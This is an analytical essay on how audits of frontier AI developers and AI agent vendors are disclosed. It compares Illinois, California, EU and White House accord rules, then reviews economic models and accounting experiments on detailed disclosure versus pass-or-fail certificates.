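California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, don't require audits. They rely on developers' own disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Developers must publish a framework and, when they release a model, a transparency report. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a self-described policy commitment".

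A developer in California might truthfully report that an outside group tested its model for cyberattack skills and that the results were below the developer's threshold for concern. But the group may have asked for a month and been given a week, or may have thought the threshold too high, and the developer has no duty to publish the group's own account. The Illinois audit report will at least be in the auditor's words, though with parts left out.

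The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, full reports on the risks and safeguards of their most capable models. They publish summaries only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code calls for outside evaluators to test many of these models, but the developer still writes the main report.

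A regulator in the EU may see much more than one in Illinois, but a journalist in the EU may see less of the outside auditor's work. I would not give up either advantage to get the other, and a law could easily provide both.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

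In the accord, the companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee receive reports from all three. The accord names no other reader of the external auditor's work.

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories expect the accord's four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the accord does not require anyone to publish a report, a summary or even the auditor's name, so a company could keep every promise in it without its customers learning anything about what the auditor found.

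The accord also doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to look at only a few of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can perform them, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord, which is about a page long.

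Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings so that boards, regulators and customers can judge them. This would help deployers a good deal, but she doesn't ask for the same reports to be made public.

The accord mentions that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

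| | Outside check | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Redacted audit report | Summary and redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Incident reports and other filings | Developer's framework and transparency reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside testing of many models | Developer's full reports | Summarised versions, where needed |
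| White House accord | Audit or evaluation, no set frequency | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

### Proposals for what to publish

Brundage and colleagues propose four depths of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. A developer could publish "AAL-1" next to the auditor's conclusion, and readers would know that the auditor had spent weeks on the work and had taken much of the company's account on trust. Illinois has no equivalent label, so readers there will have to compare methodology sections.

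A level describes the auditor's effort, not the findings. Most outsiders would depend on the public summary for the findings, while boards and some regulators would see the full report. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone isn't enough, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also expect good audits to support more confident investment and deployment, especially in high-stakes sectors.

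Having the auditor confirm that the summary is fair is better than letting the developer write it alone, but a fair summary could still omit the one failure that matters to a particular deployer.

Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators publish much more. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with editorial control for the evaluator and only narrow rights for the company to redact. Under Illinois law, the auditor writes the report, but the developer writes the summary and decides what to black out. An evaluator with editorial control would decide whether to include a near miss and how to describe it.

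Quarterly reports suit an industry in which a developer may replace its main model several times between annual audits. But they would take up staff time, and an evaluator hurrying to meet a deadline might publish findings before understanding them. Even an evaluator with full editorial control has a reason to soften criticism if they want the company to invite them back.

Amodei has also proposed limits on what a developer may redact. His support matters because his own company would have to follow them, and because developers usually have the most to gain from broad redaction rights. But the accord he signed has no such limits, and his proposal doesn't bind his competitors.

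The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is more cautious. It treats outside assessments as a useful addition to a developer's own testing, though how useful depends on the case, and it stresses protecting sensitive information. Its members have an obvious interest in controlling what outsiders publish, but they also know better than most people which details would help an attacker. Methods for testing frontier models are also still changing so quickly that a detailed result could mislead readers within months.

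Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will take part. If a developer can refuse an evaluator, demands for detailed publication may lead it to do so, leaving the public worse off than with a summary. This is a serious objection to asking for too much under the White House accord, or from companies that host evaluators voluntarily. It is much weaker in Illinois, where a large developer can't refuse the audit, though it could still respond by writing a vaguer framework or being less open with the auditor.

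### The forty controls in Illinois

Suppose the vendor with 40 controls is a large frontier developer and the auditor finds the same three exceptions, in staff access, filtering of non-English content, and incident drills.

The auditor in Illinois would first have to decide whether each exception was relevant to the Act. The departed employees' accounts matter if they gave access to unreleased models. The filter matters if the prompts asked for help with something like a biological weapon, but probably not if they tried to make the agent insult a customer. The missed drill could be the clearest deviation, because the developer had promised in its framework to hold one every quarter. If the developer had promised only to "apply appropriate filters", a filter that missed 12 per cent of the test prompts might not break that promise.

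If the auditor again judged all three exceptions immaterial, the report could state that the developer had substantially complied and mention none of them. They might appear in the assessment of internal controls, but only if the auditor chose to include that much detail.

If the auditor judged the filter failure to be material, the report would have to describe and explain it. The developer could redact the languages and the failure rate on public safety grounds. The public would probably learn that a filter had a weakness, and the bank that wanted to serve Spanish speakers would have to ask whether the weakness affected Spanish.

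The public would probably see all three exceptions in the kind of report that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The company could still ask to remove something dangerous, such as the wording of the prompts that got through, but a redaction that narrow would leave in the number of misses and the languages.

Readers would also learn of a failure much sooner from quarterly reports. If the filter failed in January 2029 and the auditor delivered a report on the whole year in March 2030, the developer could wait until April 2030 to publish it, 15 months after the failure. A quarterly report might appear in April or May 2029, giving the bank nearly a year longer to add its own filter but the developer less time to repair the fault before attackers read about it. Until the repair was finished, the evaluator could leave the affected languages out of the published report and tell the bank about them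 in confidence.

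## Economic theory of detailed disclosure and pass-or-fail certificates

Economists have long compared full results with simple pass marks, mostly in studies of sellers, schools and banks. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 shows that someone making a decision alone never does worse, on average, with a more detailed signal than with a less detailed one, because they can ignore the extra detail. This assumes that the detail takes no effort to read.

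The bank that wants an AI agent for Spanish speakers illustrates this. Suppose one in five vendors with a favourable opinion has a filter that is weak in Spanish, a weak filter would cost the bank $200,000, and a second filter would prevent the loss for $50,000. If the bank has only the certificate, it does nothing, because its expected loss of $40,000 is less than the price of the second filter. If it has the full table of results, it buys the second filter only when the vendor's own is weak, which costs $10,000 on average. The table is therefore worth $30,000 to this bank. A bank without Spanish-speaking customers gains nothing from the table but is not harmed by it.

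Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, explain that Blackwell's result assumes that disclosure does not change what it describes and that readers do not need to guess what other readers will do. The example also assumes that the bank can read the table without effort or expense and that the vendor has agreed to an audit. All four assumptions can fail for AI audits.

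### Readers who can't take in everything

If the bank had to pay a specialist $35,000 to interpret the table, it would be better off with the certificate. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to explain to a patient his contribution to the study of ulcers. He might have to teach the patient four years of medicine first. The information would help the patient choose a doctor, but not enough to justify the effort.

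The value of a short summary depends on who writes it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has a number of facts about a product and a buyer who can absorb only a few of them. The salesman reports the most favourable facts. The buyer expects this and assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a vendor that could show only five of its 40 test results would show its best five. A sensible buyer wouldn't be fooled, but still wouldn't know which controls had failed. An auditor could instead pick the five results that matter most to customers, which is a good reason to have the auditor write the summary that Illinois leaves to the developer.

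Readers' limited attention is a better reason to add a summary than to withhold the table. A reader who stops after the first page of a long report loses little if that page is a fair summary. Specialists can still read the table and may pass on what they find.

Ordinary consumers may also cope with detail better than regulators expect. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) recounts how Congress asked the US Federal Trade Commission in 2005 to consider replacing the figures on its energy labels for appliances with stars. The Commission ran its own tests and found that consumers learned most from the exact expected energy cost. But a yearly cost in dollars is much easier to use than 40 rows of test results.

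With a full warranty, some buyers could do without either a detailed disclosure or a certificate. Grossman shows that such a warranty can replace information about quality when that information is too expensive to explain or verify. If a vendor reimburses a shop for all its losses when the agent fails, the shop doesn't need to know how often failures happen. This could suit small deployers, but only for losses that someone can observe and money can repair. It wouldn't protect a stranger harmed by a cyberattack that the agent assisted.

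### When silence is bad news

If buyers want details, good vendors have a reason to publish them even when no law requires it. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but is not allowed to lie. If he says that a box holds "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. He therefore does best by giving the exact number. Economists call this "unravelling", and Milgrom proves a similar result.

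Among several vendors, unravelling works in steps. Suppose ten vendors have full audit reports, each with a different number of exceptions from zero to nine. If all ten stay silent, buyers expect 4.5 exceptions from each, so the five vendors with four or fewer gain by publishing. The average among the silent vendors is now seven, so the vendors with five and six exceptions publish too. The vendor with seven follows, then the one with eight. Only the vendor with nine exceptions stays silent, and buyers can infer that it has the worst report.

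Unravelling clearly hasn't happened in the market for AI certificates so far. KPMG and ElevenLabs left the number of failures out of their announcements, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that both did very badly. Unravelling requires that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can verify it, and that they know the seller has something to disclose. A vendor may withhold a report because it would help attackers, or because vendors in its industry always do. Buyers can then infer much less about the results from its silence.

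Buyers also can't hold silence against a vendor if they don't know that an audit took place. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, and he leaves open what happens otherwise. Announcing every audit, even without its findings, would therefore be useful because readers could ask what the vendor was hiding. A wary reader should likewise suspect the worst of a blacked-out passage unless the auditor has published a redaction statement confirming that nothing important is missing.

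Harbaugh and To (2017) find in *False Modesty* that firms may withhold even good news when readers have some information of their own. Among firms with good news, the weakest gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make a firm look weak. A well-regarded AI developer might therefore reasonably avoid advertising a certificate that almost any developer could get. Harbaugh and To find that this problem disappears when the standard is difficult enough or the grades are fine-grained enough, which favours a demanding certificate or a detailed one.

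### Why a certifier might reveal very little

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that such a certifier passes all but the very worst firms. Almost every firm will pay a high fee because none wants buyers to mistake it for one of the few that failed.

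A certifier can have a large incentive to withhold detail. Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that buyers pay each firm the quality they expect from it, and that the certifier's fee is a firm's only cost. If nearly every firm passes, buyers expect a quality of about 0.5 from a certified firm and about 0 from any other. Each firm will pay up to 0.5 for a certificate, so the certifier earns about 0.5 per firm in the market. If the certifier published exact scores, weaker firms would stop applying. The most profitable fee would be 0.25, half the firms would pay it, and the certifier would earn 0.125 per firm in the market, a quarter of what it earns by telling buyers almost nothing.

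Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but that may be too optimistic for some markets. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor find that more competition among credit rating agencies can raise or lower welfare. In their model, the agencies keep ratings coarse to maximise revenue, but coarse ratings may still be best for society.

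The incentive to reveal little may also be weaker when firms can improve their products. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a seller that chooses the quality of its product. It finds that a certifier gives the seller a reason to choose higher quality, though still lower than if buyers were fully informed. The certifier can earn as much from full disclosure as from much vaguer certificates. AI vendors can improve their products, so a profit-seeking certifier wouldn't necessarily lose money by publishing more. A certifier's preference for brief certificates is not good evidence that buyers prefer them.

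### How a pass mark can inform the public better

Harbaugh and Rasmusen conclude that even a certifier who cares only about informing the public may do better with coarse grades, because more firms will agree to be assessed.

Their simplest case again has quality ranging evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and an assessment costs the firm c. The assessor makes no mistakes. The public's remaining uncertainty is measured by the variance, the average squared gap between a firm's true quality and the buyers' best guess. For values spread evenly over an interval of length L, the variance is L²/12. With no information, buyers guess 0.5 for every firm, and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

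Suppose the assessor publishes exact scores and only firms above some cutoff x take part. A participating firm of quality q earns q − c. Buyers know that the remaining firms have quality between 0 and x, so they pay each one the average, x/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way, so x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c. Buyers know the exact quality of every firm above 2c. Firms below 2c make up a share 2c of the total, and their quality has a variance of (2c)²/12, so the overall uncertainty is 2c × (2c)²/12, or 2c³/3.

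If c is 0.1, the 80 per cent of firms above 0.2 take part, and the remaining uncertainty is only 0.0007. If c is 0.45, only the 10 per cent above 0.9 take part, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.061. The public then knows a lot about those few excellent firms but hardly anything about the rest.

Now suppose that the assessor publishes only whether a firm is above 0.5. Buyers expect a quality of 0.75 from firms that pass and 0.25 from the others. Passing is therefore worth 0.5, and every firm above the mark applies if c is at most 0.5. Buyers then know which half of the range each firm is in, and the variance within each half is 0.5²/12, or 0.021. This variance is the same whether c is 0.1 or 0.45.

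The difference comes from firms of middling quality. When c is 0.45, a firm of quality 0.6 would keep only 0.15 after an exact assessment but receive 0.45 by staying out, so it stays out. With a pass mark, it would keep 0.30 by taking part and receive 0.25 by staying out, so it takes part. Exact scores inform the public better than a pass mark when c is below about 0.315, where 2c³/3 equals 1/48, and worse when c is above it.

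A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, is more informative than either of these. It gives exact scores to the top firms and a plain pass to those in the middle. In this example, firms between c and 2c get a pass and firms above 2c get an exact score. That leaves two groups of width c whose exact quality is unknown, with a total uncertainty of c³/6. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, when firms can decline a costly assessment, the most informative scheme is always either honors grading or a pass mark, never exact grading.

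| What the assessor publishes | Firms taking part, c = 0.1 | Uncertainty, c = 0.1 | Firms taking part, c = 0.45 | Uncertainty, c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.083 | None | 0.083 |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Exact scores | 80% | 0.0007 | 10% | 0.061 |
| Honors | 90% | 0.0002 | 55% | 0.015 |

The cost c is the cost of an audit as a share of what a firm would gain if buyers thought it the best in the market instead of the worst. If an audit costs $450,000, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most basic kind, c is 0.1 for a large vendor that could gain $4.5 million from the better reputation and 0.45 for a startup that could gain $1 million. Exact disclosure might therefore work well among large vendors while driving most small ones away.

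The model uses the same cost c for every scheme, but disclosing more detail may add to the cost. A vendor that publishes its failures may lose secrets to competitors or have to repair faults in a hurry. Suppose an audit costs 0.3 and publishing the details costs another 0.05. At a cost of 0.3, exact disclosure would leave an uncertainty of 0.018, slightly less than the pass mark leaves. At 0.35, it would leave 0.029, which is more than the pass mark leaves.

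A good general reputation can also make firms reluctant to accept exact grading. Harbaugh and Rasmusen consider a market where high quality is more common than low quality, so buyers think fairly well of firms they know nothing about. If c is above one third, no firm will accept exact grading, but some will still apply for a pass-or-fail certificate. Leading AI developers that customers already trust could be in this position.

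The model is least helpful to a deployer who considers only certified vendors. Exact scores would let that deployer know the quality of every vendor on its list, however short, whereas a vendor certified with a pass mark could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Variance also gives the same weight to mistaking a 0.9 for a 0.8 as to mistaking a 0.3 for a 0.2, though the second mistake could be far more dangerous. An AI agent also doesn't have a single quality score. A vendor may be excellent in English and poor in Spanish, which neither a pass mark nor an overall score would reveal.

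### What a legal requirement changes

If every firm must be assessed and publish its exact score, the uncertainty in the example falls to zero. A compulsory pass mark would still leave 0.021. Harbaugh and Rasmusen conclude that coarse grades have no advantage once firms can't refuse assessment, and existing environmental labels broadly fit this. Of 174 voluntary labels from wealthy countries, they found that only five had exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five compulsory labels did. But five compulsory labels is a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons for choosing detailed ones.

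The participation argument for brief certificates therefore has little force against Illinois's rule for the largest developers. It still applies to most vendors of AI agents, which the rule doesn't cover. It would also regain force if a developer could withdraw after seeing the findings.

A legal requirement also weakens the case for protecting trade secrets. Goldstein and Sapra mostly set this concern aside because competitors gain what a firm loses when they learn from its disclosures, so society may lose little or nothing overall. A vendor deciding whether to volunteer for an audit will still care about its own loss, but a legislature has less reason to. I think this goes a little too far for AI, since developers may invest less in safeguards that rivals can copy at once. Still, the argument is a reason for Illinois to be much stricter about trade-secret redactions than about security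 redactions, because an attacker's gain doesn't benefit society.

Auditors may find out less if developers know that everything will become public. Berlin, in *Disclosure of stress test results*, examines regulators' argument that confidentiality encourages bankers to speak frankly to examiners. He finds that regulators have to treat banks more leniently to get truthful answers. An AI auditor could face the same choice between leniency and candor after an engineer mentions a weakness that the tests missed. A legal right to see documents and run tests would reduce the auditor's dependence on such conversations, though probably not eliminate it.

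### Firms that prepare for the test

Firms also behave differently when they know outsiders will see the results. Goldstein and Sapra discuss this for bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates whether each bank could survive a severe recession. US law requires these results to be published, but not those of ordinary bank examinations.

They describe a model in which a bank's managers choose between two sets of loans. One brings in more cash early, while the other is worth more overall. Investors see the cash but can't tell which loans produced it. If the bank reports only at the end, the managers choose the more valuable loans. If it also reports halfway through, they may choose the loans that pay early, because a good interim result raises the share price. The extra report makes the price more accurate given the loans the bank has made, but it can lead the bank to make worse loans.

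An AI developer that had to publish its filter's failure rate every quarter might similarly block the prompts it expected the auditor to use, instead of spending a year on a more general fix. The published rate would fall, but the filter might do no better against new kinds of attack.

Goldstein and Sapra compare this with students who study only for the exam. They recommend that regulators explain the basic elements of the test but keep its full specification from the banks. They also want regulators to publish detailed information on each bank's risks alongside any individual results, so that investors can spot a bank that has only made itself look good for the test. An AI auditor could follow this advice by keeping its prompts secret and changing them each time, while publishing the languages, the types of attack, the number of prompts and the number of misses. Gaming is therefore a much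 stronger reason to hide the questions than to hide the results.

A pass mark gives a developer just below it a strong reason to improve, but a developer comfortably above it gains nothing from doing better. If every developer builds its filters to pass the same test, the filters may also all have the same blind spot. Goldstein and Sapra raise this concern about banks that copy the regulator's model instead of developing their own.

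### Readers who watch each other

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that readers can act without worrying about one another, which a bank's depositors can't do. If enough of them withdraw their money, the bank may fail even though its loans are sound, so each depositor has to consider how the others will react to bad news.

Goldstein and Sapra explain the consequences with a model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Each reader has private information with precision β and sees a public report with precision α. Readers want to act correctly but also to act like each other, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about matching. Each reader gives private information a weight of β(1 − r) / (β(1 − r) + α) and gives the public report the rest. If the two sources are equally precise and r is 0, each gets half the weight. If r is 0.5, private information gets one third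 and the public report two thirds, although the report is no more accurate.

There is some evidence that lenders behave this way. In 1998 Argentina announced that its public credit registry would add about 540,000 smaller borrowers. Goldstein and Sapra describe a study in which lenders who already had negative information about such borrowers lent them less after the announcement. These lenders had learned nothing new about the borrowers, but they knew that other lenders soon would.

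This problem is probably milder for AI vendors than for banks. If half of a vendor's customers leave, its filter still works as well as before. But a hospital may choose a vendor partly because other hospitals use it, so one alarming figure could have more influence than it deserves, especially if it comes from only 50 test prompts. Goldstein and Sapra advise regulators to publish individual results only when they are precise and, if the news is bad, to explain how the bank will fix the problem. For AI audits, that would mean larger samples, clear margins of error and a date for the repair.

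A public report can also discourage people from doing their own research. In financial markets, traders may do less research once a regulator has published its own. A bank that received a detailed audit might likewise skip its own tests in Spanish. The danger is greatest when the report covers something readers could have investigated better. A deployer knows its customers better than the auditor does. But it usually can't inspect a vendor's access controls or incident log, so disclosing those is unlikely to discourage much outside research.

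Goldstein and Sapra suggest that regulators could avoid several of these problems by publishing combined results for all banks. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the banking system is stable. Combined results for AI developers would be nearly useless to a deployer choosing between two vendors, or to a journalist checking whether one developer kept its promises.

Other economists oppose withholding individual results even for banks. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold them from its Covid-19 analysis, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure was the main purpose of a stress test and that secrecy would damage the tests' credibility. Goldstein and Sapra also favour disclosure overall, partly because it exposes the regulator to scrutiny. They contrast the American tests of 2009, in which regulators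 announced in advance what would happen to banks that failed, with the European tests of 2010, which did little to improve the regulators' reputation. AI auditors need this scrutiny at least as much, since the companies they assess often pay them. Outsiders can judge whether an auditor was too lenient only if they can see what it tested and found.

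## Experiments on how readers understand assurance reports

Economists who model auditing tend to assume that readers understand whatever an auditor publishes. Accounting researchers have tested this by giving people invented audit reports that differ in one respect, such as the level of assurance, and asking how much they trust the company's information. Most of these experiments use company accounts or sustainability reports, which cover topics such as greenhouse gases and water use. Checking sustainability reports is more like auditing AI because it is mostly voluntary, companies usually buy limited assurance, and many readers know little about the work involved.

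### Can readers tell the two levels apart?

*An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance* (Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett, 2003), one of the larger experiments, compared 792 shareholders' responses to a high-assurance report and to four formats that auditors were using for moderate assurance, roughly what accountants now call limited assurance. The shareholders generally recognised that the moderate reports offered less assurance. The only clear difference among the four formats was that readers took more assurance from an opinion on the auditor's procedures than from a positive conclusion followed by a paragraph on its limitations. The plain statement of limitations seems to have made readers more cautious, as it should, while the account of procedures may simply have sounded thorough.

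Later results are much less consistent. In *Assurance of sustainability reports*, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) found that assurance made a report seem more reliable but that the level of assurance had no overall effect. The level mattered only in combination with the auditor's identity. Readers had more confidence in reasonable assurance from a top-tier accounting firm than from a specialist consultant, but they made no such distinction for limited assurance. A little-known AI evaluation group might therefore get less credit for a deep audit than a famous accounting firm would.

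Some readers even mistake limited assurance for the higher level. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 American retail investors. When the auditor covered the accounts and the sustainability information in one combined report, the level of assurance made no difference. When the sustainability report stood alone, investors found the company's information more credible, and were more willing to invest, if the assurance was limited rather than reasonable. In an earlier version of the study, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017), participants thought the limited report conveyed more assurance than the reasonable one. One possible reason is that "nothing has come to our attention" sounds like full approval, whereas "reasonable"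 in everyday English can mean no better than fair.

Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, got a similar result from 153 Americans recruited online. Each read a company's emissions report, which contained either good or bad news and came with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance. Compared with no assurance, limited assurance made good news more believable, but reasonable assurance did not. Neither level made any difference to bad news, which people already believed more readily than good news when there was no assurance.

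AI vendors' announcements about their certificates tend to contain only good news, and a weak form of assurance may be enough to make them convincing. Sheldon and Jenkins warn that companies could use limited assurance to manage impressions. They add that readers may believe a report has been assured when nobody has checked it.

### How large the gap is

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, measured the expectation gap by giving the same material to 117 MBA students, who stood in for retail investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read about an electronics manufacturer's progress in using less fresh water. The auditor's report gave either reasonable or limited assurance, and the limited version included a warning that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination". Participants then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the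 information was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

| Average rating | Auditors, reasonable | Students, reasonable | Auditors, limited | Students, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly stated | 7.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Accurate | 7.6 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Complete | 7.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| All three | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 |

The auditors and students broadly agreed about reasonable assurance. The students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but it lowered their confidence by only 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 points for the auditors.

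The remaining gap of 0.7 points is modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would be more confident than a randomly chosen auditor about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3 points. The evidence that the gap is wider for limited than for reasonable assurance is also fairly weak. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Bhaskar and colleagues had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test.

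Nearly all of the gap comes from the first two questions. On completeness, students with the limited report were almost as doubtful as the auditors. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the gap separately for each of the three questions, so this is only a hint that ordinary readers can suspect an omission even when they overrate the accuracy of what the report includes.

The experiment also used auditors' ratings as its benchmark, but auditors might have too little confidence in limited assurance or too much in reasonable assurance. The experiment could not detect either error, because the company was fictional and nobody could know whether its water figures were right.

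The gap could be larger outside the laboratory for another reason. To rule out inattention, Bhaskar and colleagues asked participants to identify the level of assurance, corrected those who got it wrong and made them try again. They therefore measured the gap only among people who knew which kind of report they had read.

*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) describes an experiment with 87 business students in Egypt. Although the students first read an explanation of limited and reasonable assurance, 39 of them (45 per cent) failed to identify the level they had been shown, and the researchers dropped their answers. The other 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance, whether or not an audit firm had provided it, with no significant difference between the two types of provider. But they all saw the limited report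 first, so they may have guessed what the researchers expected. For anyone designing a public certificate, the 45 per cent error rate is arguably the more useful result.

Sheldon and Jenkins describe an experiment by Low and Boo suggesting that a contrasting statement helps less-informed readers tell levels of assurance apart. Under American standards, a limited-assurance report mentions that a higher level exists, but a reasonable-assurance report does not mention the lower one. With these reports, only better-informed readers could distinguish the two levels. When both reports included a contrasting statement, less-informed readers could too. An AI auditor could add a sentence such as "this is the higher of two levels of assurance and required much more testing than the lower" to even the shortest certificate.

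### Does explaining the audit correct readers' beliefs?

Standard-setters have tried to close the expectation gap by revising ISA 700, the international standard for audit reports on company accounts, to require a description of the managers' responsibilities, the auditor's responsibilities and what an audit involves. In *The ISA 700 Auditor’s Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012) gave German auditors and users of accounts a summary of a company's accounts with either this full report or the auditor's opinion alone. They then asked participants who was responsible for what and how reliable the accounts were.

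The explanations did not narrow the gap between users and auditors, who still disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities whichever version they had read. Gold and colleagues suggest that the opinion alone may be enough for users. An earlier version of the project, *Financial Statement Users' Perceptions of the IAASB's ISA 700 Unqualified Auditor's Report* by Gold, Gronewold and Pott, covered Germany and the Netherlands and included both financial analysts and students among the users.

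Experience in finance doesn't remove these disagreements. In *Investors', Auditors', and Lenders' Understanding of the Message Conveyed* (Asare and Wright, 2012), auditors, bankers and retail investors reviewed a hypothetical company with a standard audit report. The bankers and investors considered the report more important for judging the risk of fraud than the auditors did. A bank's purchasing staff might similarly treat a favourable AI attestation as evidence about a subject that the auditor barely examined.

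The ISA 700 result is a good argument against filling AI audit reports with general paragraphs about what an audit is. It is a weaker argument against control-by-control reports, because the ISA 700 explanations are nearly the same for every company, so readers have little reason to read them more than once and can't use them to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020), in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, came closer to testing specific detail. They tested the assumption behind ISAE 3000 that readers can judge the depth of limited assurance from the auditor's description of the work. Participants read an assurance report on greenhouse-gas emissions. Some versions included a procedure needed for reasonable assurance, while others stated that the auditor had not performed it.

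The description of the auditor's work made no significant difference to readers' confidence, but a positively worded conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each raised it. Readers apparently relied on the wording of the verdict, even though the description was the better guide to what the auditor had done.

This suggests that a frank summary of work may not protect readers. If customers read like these participants, many would be just as confident when an AI auditor said it had not tested the access controls as when it had tested them. The auditor could reduce this risk by stating the omission in the conclusion, for example "we give no assurance on access controls", instead of leaving it in a list of procedures.

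The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. More importantly, Vera-Muñoz and colleagues varied which procedures the report described, not what the auditor found. A reader needs to know a good deal about auditing to see why a missing procedure matters, and much less to see why it matters that a filter missed six of 50 harmful prompts. Test results may therefore influence readers who pass over the description of the tests.

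### Does added detail change decisions or only attention?

Research on critical audit matters comes closer to testing the effect of findings. Critical audit matters are the parts of an audit that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB (2017), requires auditors to describe each one and how they dealt with it.

Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) tested a critical audit matter paragraph on business-school graduates who invest in individual shares. Those who read it were more likely to change their investment decision than those who read a standard audit report or those who received the same information in the managers' notes to the accounts. Readers therefore responded both to the information and to who provided it.

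The second comparison is directly relevant to AI audits, where companies often write the public account themselves, as developers will with their summaries in Illinois. If readers of AI audits behave the same way, a weakness could affect them less when the developer describes it than when the auditor does, even if the developer's summary is complete and accurate.

Christensen and colleagues also found that the effect shrank when an added paragraph explained how the matter had been resolved. Such an explanation could help readers of a control-by-control report, because a filter that the vendor has repaired and the auditor has retested deserves less concern than one that still fails. But a vendor's promise to fix the filter next quarter might reassure readers almost as much, with far less reason, so an auditor should state whether it has tested the repair.

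Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, studied audit matters involving very uncertain estimates. Their participants included MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys. Naming such a matter in the audit report lowered participants' confidence before any error had come to light. *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), UT Austin's account of the research, describes the disclosure as an implied disclaimer, as though the auditor were vouching less firmly for that part of the accounts.

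Readers are sometimes right to trust an estimate less when it is hard to audit, because such estimates are probably more likely to be wrong. But the auditor has also examined the estimate closely and accepted it, so readers who take the paragraph only as a warning may end up with too little confidence in the area that received the most work.

An exception in an AI audit is more serious than a critical audit matter because the auditor has seen a control fail, so readers should respond to it more strongly. They could still draw the wrong conclusion when they compare vendors. Suppose one auditor sends a filter 500 difficult prompts and lists 20 misses, while another sends a rival's filter 25 easy prompts and lists none. If readers treat each listed failure as a warning and ignore the description of the test, as the emissions experiment suggests they might, they will prefer the vendor whose auditor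 ran the weaker test.

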